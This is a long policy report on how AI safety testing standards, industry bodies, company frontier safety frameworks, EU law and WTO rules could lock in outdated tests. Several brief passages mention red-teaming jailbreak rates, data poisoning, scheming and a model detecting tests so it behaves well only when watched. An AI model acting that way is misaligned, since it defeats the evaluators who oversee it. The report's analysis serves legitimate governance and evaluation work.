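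Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the tests could become compulsory for models on the American market once they had proved effective. The body would also decide which models count as "frontier". If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

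The plan soon lost its government half:

- In July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a body of this kind under the SEC. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful".
- By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body among themselves. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.
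- On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two.
- Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, its founders had considered several well-known people to run it but had not said what it could do to a company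 that broke its rules.

The comparison with FINRA is weakest here. American stockbrokers can't leave FINRA and carry on as before, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Without similar backing, the new authority would have to rely on contracts, reputation and pressure from customers to bind its founders.

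### Whose interests the new bodies would serve

Critics make two opposing charges against industry-run bodies. One is that the rules will be too lenient, a complaint FINRA has faced for years. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, but SLCG's analysis of public records found at least 13 that should have received it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it isn't disinterested, but the gap is still hard to dismiss.

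The other charge is that the rules will be too hard on everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest too. Still, a test that costs a million dollars to run is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for Google, whatever anyone intended.

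Both charges could be true of the same rules. The founders could standardise the tests they already run, which would cost them almost nothing to pass but cost their rivals a good deal to adopt. If the tests were also good, the public would benefit as well as the incumbents.

The usual reply is that the body needs the laboratories' money and expertise. Hassabis argues that it needs large funds, mostly from industry, to hire the best technical people and pay for computing. The laboratories also know their models better than anyone. To address the worry about control, Hassabis proposed a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", as quoted by SiliconANGLE, though Kahn presumes the companies would also have seats. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer "obviously self-serving" but says democratic governments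 could build on it.

The argument about money is a good reason for industry to pay, but the companies don't have to run the body, because a levy could fund it. Euro NCAP, whose members are mainly governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has kept making its tests harder. A better argument for the companies' plan is that the federal version had stalled, so the realistic alternative in late 2026 may have been no common body.

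The four bodies differ in how easily they could replace an outdated test:

| Body | Who decides | Force of its documents | Main obstacle to replacing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National members, with one vote each | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them | A quarter of the votes can block a new text |
| JTC 21 | National members, with more weight for larger countries; the Commission can refuse the result | Presumption of conformity once the Commission accepts them | A second round of drafting, voting and Commission review |
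| Appia | Member companies | Voluntary, but customers may demand them | Contracts and evidence that depend on the old version |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled; three companies are planning it | Voluntary, with undefined enforcement | The founders' willingness to face a harder test |

Three companies can agree to drop a test far faster than 45 countries can, so procedural lock-in is much less of a worry for the planned authority than for SC 42. But the speed helps only if the founders want a harder test, and they will sometimes have a model awaiting release that might fail it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads research at the AI safety non-profit LawZero, wants a clear timetable for making Hassabis's scheme mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies meet its standards. The audits would need to cover the tests too, because an auditor whom the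 authority certifies to run its tests has little reason to report that the tests have stopped working.

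## From laboratory practice to draft standard: the documents on AI testing

A committee's first draft usually builds on someone's existing practice, whoever controls the committee. For AI safety, that practice comes from government institutes and AI developers. The institutes have written software and guidance for running tests, and some of their material has reached SC 42. The developers have written rules for what they will do when a test reveals a dangerous ability, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have built on those rules. The two sets of documents rarely refer to each other.

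### Testing software from Singapore and the UK

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, developed a testing toolkit called AI Verify and later the Starter Kit, guidance on testing applications built on language models. The AI Verify Foundation, also in Singapore, offers a testing program called Moonshot. AISI released a similar program, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024. Both programs send tasks to a model, record the results, and come with many public tests installed.

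In June 2026, AISI released more of its software along with a manual, the Engineering Playbook. AISI suggests that other organisations use it as a "reference architecture" for their own testing platforms, though researchers can adopt single components. If enough laboratories build on Inspect, its way of recording and scoring tests becomes a convention without a vote, even if they keep changing the tests themselves.

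### NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guidance

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three sections, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI published it on 30 January 2026, took comments until the end of March, and asked readers which of the practices already existed and which were only emerging.

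Members of the Network, which was working on the same subject, met in San Diego in December 2025. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on and several they left open. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft, and that CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

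In July 2026, the Network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for organisations that test other people's models (third-party evaluators). The Network openly built on NIST AI 800-2, from which it took three principles for designing a protocol: results should be comparable and reflect real use, and the cost should be reasonable. It also took a method from AISI for tuning a test, and it refers readers to Singapore's Starter Kit on practical matters such as how many times to repeat each question. It recommends software such as Inspect and Moonshot, which come from two of its own members.

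The Network also renamed NIST's "performance optimisation" as "capability elicitation", the process of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. It left AI agents for later, though NIST's draft covers them, and put the interpretation of results out of scope, though NIST gave a whole section to analysis and reporting. The February list included a recommendation that evaluators consider different languages and cultures, but the July document contains no practice for doing so.

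AISI's method for tuning a test shows how easily a suggestion could become a bad rule. Suppose a test has 200 questions. The Network suggests, as a starting point, exploring with 2 to 5 of them, tuning prompts and settings on 70–80%, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune their prompts to the questions that are scored. But if the final score uses only 50 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 if all 200 counted. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions matters more. A committee that copied the percentages but left out the footnote would make final scores on small tests needlessly imprecise.

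The Network's advice on comparability is mostly good protection against lock-in. Evaluators who want to see the best each model can do may vary the prompts and settings between models, but they should always score the answers in the same way, with the same grader. This lets them keep improving the prompts and settings, where methods change fastest. But the grader is often another language model. If ten testing firms share a grader, any firm that switches to a more accurate one makes its scores harder to compare with the other nine's.

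### What the Network left out

The July document covers existing tests with automatic scoring, mostly of what a model is able to do. It excludes:

- red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, for example, an internet search
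- expert assessments of specialised work, and the newer field of open-world tests

It also leaves out how to build a new test. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats these limits prominently.

The guidance does not cover Zero Energy, because the models in it act as agents. It also does not cover tests of whether a model behaves dangerously without being asked. The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and other protocols for the rest. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will focus particularly on agents in its next round of work.

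The purpose has also shifted. The Network dropped the word "safety" from its name, and the document's stated aim is to support "trusted adoption" of AI by businesses and governments. One of its examples is the trade-off in a hiring application between missing good candidates and letting through poor ones. Good advice for that case may also help with measuring an AI system's hacking ability, but a regulator should not assume that guidance written for buyers covers the dangers to everyone else.

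The Network itself warns of the most serious risk in its approach, which is that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so that evaluators measure a convenient substitute for what they care about. For example, a computer can easily score multiple-choice questions about biology, but a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes months and needs human participants. The Network advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, to check a sample of automatic scores against human judgements, and to keep using human review.

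The same pressure affects the people who write guidance. Automated tests are cheap, common and easy to describe, so the first international document covers them. If a standards committee now looks for agreed practice on AI testing, it will find that the practice for automated tests is the best organised. The first standards could therefore favour what is easiest to score, even if nobody on the committee prefers it.

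### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

SC 42's series on testing AI is ISO/IEC 42119. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. Parts 2, 7 and 8 are the most relevant to safety tests. All three are technical specifications, which are lighter documents than full international standards.

| Part | Subject | Main ancestors | Latest known stage |
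|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, on software testing | Published November 2025 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Red-team practice, fitted to 29119 where appropriate | Approved project, in preparation (August 2026) |
| 8 | Generative AI systems that take and return text | Singapore's tools, the institutes' joint tests, other SC 42 work | Working group had a draft (June 2026) |

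Part 2 probably grew out of a January 2022 proposal on testing AI systems. The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* records the proposal, and an early description of Part 2 in ISO/IEC's catalogue entry has the same wording. If that is its origin, Part 2 took almost four years and began before ChatGPT existed.

Part 2 is based mainly on an older series of software-testing standards from SC 7, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on software engineering. SC 42 wrote Part 2 with SC 7 to explain how to apply that series to AI. ISO/IEC's final draft (2025) covers the steps from identifying a system's risks to choosing tests for its data and model. It also has a section on knowledge engineering systems, which work from rules and facts that people have written down. The published version is 34 pages long and costs 159 Swiss francs.

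The AI committee extended SC 7's testing framework because it already existed, which is an example of path dependence. This is probably harmless at this level, because planning a test, documenting it and linking it to a risk are useful for any system. The reuse also means that Part 2 contains no hacking task, token budget or pass mark for a regulator to use, so it can hardly lock any of those in.

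Part 7 is about red teaming. According to ISO/IEC's project description, it will cover terminology, attack methods, planning and running the exercise, and reporting findings. It is meant to apply to every type of AI. The project began on 15 April 2025, and about 16 months later the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item on its page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

Of SC 42's documents, Part 8 comes closest to covering today's chatbots. In April 2026, Singapore hosted SC 42's plenary meeting and presented Part 8 as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) states that Part 8 builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The final draft of Part 2 had already listed the project in June 2025. ISO/IEC's project page gives its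 stage as 20.00, the start of drafting.

The proposal for Part 8 came before both NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's July document, so it can't have copied either of them. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which presented the proposal for public comment, cites earlier work: Moonshot, Inspect, a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute, and joint tests that the institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025. Part 8 and the Network's document therefore more likely share a common background than derive one from the other, though the drafters of Part 8 could still borrow from the Network before they finish.

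The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) and model inversion (recovering training data from a finished model). It also calls for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

Leaving out figures makes Part 8 last longer, but it also makes results harder to compare. Suppose an attack gets past a chatbot's safeguards once in every thousand attempts. A tester who tries 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of finding the weakness, while one who tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. Both could comply with a standard that sets no minimum. Singapore expects Part 8 to improve the "reproducibility and comparability" of results, and it could do that by requiring testers to report how many prompts they used, but a developer could still choose to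 use only 50.

Part 8 also covers less than the term "generative AI" suggests. Its examples are chatbots, summaries, recommendations and code, and the risks it lists include false answers, toxic language, bias and leaks of personal data. These risks matter, but a model that breaks into a company network is a different kind of problem. The proposal treats safety as one component of quality, and it was probably never meant to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

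### From company frameworks to legal texts

The other family of documents covers that decision. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and for what it will do when they reach stated danger levels, called capability thresholds. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a company decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without extra protection, and promises to add that protection or stop scaling up if a model reaches them.

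Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) then encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit that November, and OpenAI published its framework in December. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar documents that included thresholds. Pistillo adds that 17 Chinese developers later made comparable commitments, though these referred to "risk baselines".

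*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that recent models crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this triggered stronger security and deployment safeguards under the companies' own rules.

The idea then appeared in two legal texts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose final version the Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches. The table compares the original texts.

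| Feature | Company frameworks | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets measurable tiers, including one its model has not reached | Each company describes its own |
| Stopping | Early frameworks promised a pause if safeguards fell short | Companies go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable | No stopping point in the law |
| Outside testers | Varies | Required, with exceptions | Companies describe how they use them |
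| Serious incidents | Some have reporting procedures | Report to authorities | Report to California's emergency services office |
| Updates | Often no clear schedule | Assessment at least once a year | Review at least once a year |
| Manipulation of people | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 | One of four listed risks | Not in the definition of catastrophic risk |

In every column, the company chooses the thresholds. In their second draft, as Pistillo quotes it, the EU code's drafters asked companies to define tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final code calls for measurable tiers but lets each company define its own, which makes the tiers easier to revise and harder to compare.

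The promise to pause changed most. It was the main purpose of the early frameworks, and the EU code keeps a version of it. SB 53 instead requires companies to publish a policy and follow it, so a company whose policy never calls for a pause would not break the law by continuing.

The last row shows that lawmakers did not simply copy the industry. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks in April 2025, and three months later the EU code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that companies must always assess. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework that autumn. The texts alone don't show whether the EU influenced Google DeepMind or both were responding to the same concern.

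### How the frameworks compare with ISO's risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks were more specific than the standards about the dangers of frontier models. Some had channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO document explicitly addresses, and some provided for outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention.

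The ISO standards made it clearer what a result means. Under them, risk depends on how severe and how likely a harm is, and an organisation has to justify the level of risk it accepts. Company frameworks often tie safeguards directly to capabilities. Suppose two models are equally good at helping with a biological weapon, but one is available to a hundred vetted scientists and the other to the public. Both cross the same capability threshold, but the second poses a much greater risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards connect thresholds to severity and likelihood, and that companies explain their choice of thresholds.

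Pistillo objects instead that thresholds are too vague for outsiders to check. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a model has given a weapon-maker "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework. Pistillo proposes that bodies such as ISO and IEC agree on a list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. A model that can't detect when it is being tested, for instance, could not easily behave well only during tests. Company frameworks and laws could then refer to the list.

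Such a list would be clearer than today's thresholds, but also much easier to get locked into. It would fix a theory of how dangerous abilities develop, and everyone would then test for the steps in that theory. Pistillo's own evidence suggests caution. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 did not cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and within about a year researchers were testing for it. A list that a committee agreed on in 2023 could easily have had the same gap. Pistillo wants regular updates, and the proposal depends on committees delivering them.

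### Practice keeps moving

The older frameworks focused on testing models that were more or less finished, but developers had already begun to change this practice by late 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to evolve.

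AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, three weeks after the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. In the plan, AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI intends to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not seeking to impose requirements.

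That order of work fits the economic case for waiting, because the institute and the companies can discard a practice that fails before any committee votes on it. But a voluntary practice binds only those who choose to follow it. The White House and leading companies also chose a voluntary approach in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) largely welcomes the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* and describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

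Companies also want some formal agreement soon. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. But the industry warns that its descriptions of testing may become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, calls its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* a "snapshot of current practices". A committee that used the report as a source would need to include this warning along with the practices.

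### Guidance, specification or standard

How hard it is to correct a mistake in one of these documents depends partly on what kind of document it is.

| Form | Example | Who has to agree to a change | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute guidance | NIST AI 800-2 | The institute | None fixed |
| Network guidance | The July 2026 document | The Network's ten members | None fixed |
| Technical specification | ISO/IEC 42119, Parts 2, 7 and 8 | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote | Within 3 years |
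| Full international standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | The same, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Within 5 years at ISO |
| Company framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | The company decides, unless a law sets a minimum |
| State law | SB 53 | The legislature | None for the law as a whole |

ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, or where members may later agree on a full standard but can't yet. This makes them a sensible choice for AI testing. They also need less agreement than a full standard. The 26 to 9 vote that defeated a full cyber-range standard in the earlier example would approve a technical specification, since opponents would need 12 votes to block it. This lower threshold makes a poor specification easier to replace, but also easier to pass.

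The review periods offer limited protection against outdated tests. Ziosi and colleagues give five years for ISO standards and 3 to 12 years for IEC standards. Part 2, as a technical specification, should come up for review by November 2028. If members then voted to revise it, the revision could take another year and a half or more. AISI went from one cyber range, The Last Ones, to another, Zero Energy, in eight months. At that pace, a three-year review period would span four generations of cyber range.

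This hardly matters for Part 2, which names no range, but it would matter a great deal for a specification that named one. The committee could put the general method in the specification and keep the tasks in a separate list that a smaller group can update, much as Common Criteria keeps its product profiles apart from the main standard. None of the three parts of ISO/IEC 42119 has needed such a list so far, because none prescribes tasks for measuring dangerous abilities.

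Guidance is the easiest form to change, but only while people treat it as optional. If a government contract requires testers to follow the Network's July document, they must follow that version until someone amends the contract. The Network advises evaluators to number every version of a test, which would at least let a contract refer to "the latest version".

### Lock-in, merit or the same authors

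Three things could explain why the same ideas recur in so many documents. Separate groups may have found that the ideas work, or the same people may have written several of the documents. The third possibility, and the only one that is lock-in, is that writers kept ideas they would rather drop because too much already depends on them.

The documents surely agree on some practices because those practices are sound. Keeping the final test questions separate from those used for tuning, saving full records and reporting uncertainty are ordinary good practice in machine learning, and a committee that had never heard of AISI would probably recommend them. The evidence for many other practices is thinner. The Network's guidance rests largely on its members' experience, and it includes no trial showing that evaluators who followed it produced more accurate results than those who did not.

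Shared authorship explains more of the agreement among these documents. CAISI helped shape the consensus that it then cited as agreeing with its draft. Singapore belongs to the Network, supplied tools that the Network recommends, and proposed the ISO/IEC specification that builds on its own toolkit. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026 and wrote Inspect. The agreement therefore represents perhaps two or three independent opinions, rather than separate conclusions by ten countries and a standards committee.

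The circle of people working on risk management is also small. Marta Ziosi co-wrote the interview study of standards experts, led the comparison of company frameworks with ISO standards, and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code. Ziosi also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53. Since working on that report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Few people know the subject well, so this overlap isn't sinister. But a blind spot they share could end up in the company frameworks, the laws and the standards without anyone copying it from one to another.

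There is little sign of lock-in so far. Writers have renamed concepts, narrowed scopes, dropped a common scale and disagreed about manipulation, and nobody seems to have abandoned a change because it was too hard to make. The projects on red teaming and generative AI are still drafts.

Capability thresholds come closest to being locked in. Critics have called them vague for years, and each new text has kept them. Their survival is weak evidence of lock-in, though, because Ziosi and colleagues want to improve thresholds and Pistillo would replace them with a finer-grained version of the same idea. But thresholds have become harder to abandon. In 2023 a company could have dropped them by editing its own web page. Now SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they define and assess them, and the EU code also calls for them.

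Singer and colleagues acknowledge that acting early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", but they defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. They also expect California's first choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, to shape its approach "for years to come". Safety cases may be an early test of how easily the state can change those choices. If OpenAI or another developer decides that a safety case is a better basis for decisions than a set of thresholds, it can start using one at once, but it must keep publishing thresholds in California until the legislature changes the law.

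## Laws, trade rules and rival blocs that bind countries to a standard

California's statute binds developers directly, but a law can also work indirectly, by rewarding companies that follow a voluntary standard written by a committee rather than by legislators. Auditors, buyers and courts then begin to rely on the standard, and trade rules may give other countries a reason to copy it. Each step adds people who would have to agree before the standard could change, so it can become locked in without anyone deciding that it should be permanent.

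Much depends on how the law refers to the standard. A dated reference names one edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and a later edition has no legal effect until someone amends the reference. An undated reference means whichever edition is current, so new editions take effect automatically, but the standards committee can then change people's legal duties without a parliament's approval.

### How a standard gets legal force under the EU AI Act

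The EU uses dated references. Under the AI Act, a standard acquires legal force in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements of the Act.
2. JTC 21 drafts them, and the national members vote.
3. The Commission checks each standard against its request.
4. If satisfied, the Commission lists that edition in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
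5. Under Article 40, anyone who follows the listed standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this can be expensive. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk biometric system, such as face recognition software, may assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards (those written at the Commission's request). Otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

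Replacing a standard means repeating most of these steps. If JTC 21 publishes a better edition, the presumption still applies to the old one until the Commission lists the new one. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a listed standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing. Withdrawal removes the legal advantage of following a bad standard but doesn't provide a replacement.

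The EU's Court of Justice has given the Commission good reason to check standards slowly. It held in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. In 2024 it ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused the public free access to several such standards. That ruling should help outside researchers look for mistakes in them.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", with the approval of a committee of member states, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity, and a company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission must repeal them once it lists a harmonised standard on the same subject.

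Read literally, Article 41 applies only while no standard on the subject is listed and none is expected soon. The Commission could use it to fill a gap left by a deadlocked committee, but it could not replace an outdated listed standard without first withdrawing the listing.

### A law that waited for its standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline by a wide margin. Smith, in *What happened*, blames the delay on the committee's size and diversity, the need for consensus, and requirements in areas with "no existing state of the art". In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work, partly by letting standards skip the final ballot after a successful enquiry vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

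Lawmakers postponed the duties rather than apply them without standards. Companies did not know how to demonstrate compliance, according to the law firm Cooley. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, adds that member states had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

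| Type of high-risk system | Original start of duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These standards are voluntary, but the EU delayed a law by 16 months so that companies could have them, which suggests that a voluntary standard can become indispensable even before it is finished.

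The Commission first proposed a riskier plan. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the duties would have started some time after the standards became available, or on a backstop date at the latest. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* reports that the EU's data protection authorities warned against making the duties depend too heavily on when standards arrive. They were right to worry, because companies that dislike the duties also sit on JTC 21, and under that plan each month of argument in the committee could have delayed the duties by another month. The final text has fixed dates, so delay helps these companies only if lawmakers postpone the duties again.

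All this concerns high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Tests such as Zero Energy come under separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Standardised tests are hard to keep at the state of the art when cyber ranges fall behind it in about eight months. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published, after which following the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission's 2023 request for standards covered only high-risk systems, so Europe has had no reason yet to fix a particular hacking test in law.

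### What the WTO requires

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to stop governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards if these exist or are nearly finished. Under Article 2.5, a safety rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This gives governments much the same incentive to follow standards as Article 40 of the AI Act gives companies.

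The duty has a large exception. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Article 5.4 sets a similar duty, with a similar exception, for the procedures that check whether products comply, and an AI safety test is probably one of these procedures. If every leading model can solve a cyber range, a government has a strong argument that the range is no longer an effective test.

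The best-known case under Article 2.4 concerned an EU rule that only one species of fish, common in European waters, could be sold as "sardines". An international food standard also allowed other species under names such as "Pacific sardines", and Peru, which exported one of them, complained. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 2002, but it also held that the complaining country must prove the international standard to be effective and appropriate. By that reasoning, if a government adopted a harder AI test than the international one, any country challenging it would have to prove that the international test still worked.

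The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list the international standards bodies. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that a standards body is international only if it is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The group behind the dolphin rules admitted new members by invitation, so its definition of "dolphin-safe" was not an international standard. WTO members had agreed in 2000 on six principles for international standards, including transparency, openness and consensus.

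ISO, IEC and ITU (the "Big Three") clearly fit this description, but CEN and CENELEC do not because they are regional. The Network, with its ten members, would probably not qualify either unless it let any country join, and a body run by three American companies would be even less likely to. The United States has long argued that a body counts as international if it follows the principles, which would include some American-based organisations. The EU tends to favour the Big Three. If Washington and Brussels backed different AI tests, each could deny that the other's was international.

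The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may cover less of AI than it first appears to. It applies to goods, so it clearly covers a car or medical device that contains AI. But a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO rules on standards for services are looser. The EU notified its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, so it thought at least some of the Act was relevant. Enforcement is also weak because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

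WTO law is therefore a fairly weak constraint on a rich country with a good testing institute. It is a stronger constraint on governments that cannot tell whether the international test is out of date.

### Buyers, courts and insurers

Public purchasing can spread a standard without any regulation, as it seems to have done with ISO 9000. The WTO's separate agreement on government procurement adds some pressure, because it calls for member countries to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. It also calls for specifications to describe what a product must do rather than how it should be designed. A buyer following both rules would ask for evidence that a model resists misuse and accept more than one way of showing it.

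Some liability laws now mention AI standards directly. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence if they find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so the conditions for the defence change when NIST updates it.

Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugboats carried radios then, but the judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may lag behind. A developer that kept using a familiar test after better ones had appeared could face a similar ruling.

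The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, give developers reasons both to run any test the law names and to pay attention to better ones. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that it was defective. But a company that says it could not have known about a defect has to show that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time, which would be difficult for a developer that had ignored a better public test.

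There is little evidence on insurance. Armilla AI, a founding member of Appia, offers insurance for AI systems, which suggests that some insurers would welcome common specifications. Insurers have good reason to keep a test with a long record of results, because they need that record to set prices. But they also pay claims when the test misses a problem, so they have more reason than most to find out what it misses.

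### Replacing a named test, approval by approval

Suppose a country outside the EU requires developers to test strong models on one cyber range, set out in an ISO/IEC standard that its regulations cite by edition. The country has agreed with two other governments that each will accept the others' results. Its institute then finds that every leading model solves the range, and the government wants a harder one. The first and third times in the table are guesses. The others follow WTO members' usual recommendations of at least 60 days for comments and about six months between publishing a rule and applying it.

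| Step | Who has to agree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the range no longer separates models | The country's own institute | 2 months |
| Publish a draft rule and notify the WTO | Nobody, though other members may object | 2 months |
| Adopt the rule | A minister, or parliament if a statute names the range | 2 months |
| Wait for it to take effect | Nobody | 6 months |
| Approve laboratories to run the new range | The national accreditation body | During the wait |
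| Keep mutual recognition | Both partner governments | During the wait, if they agree |

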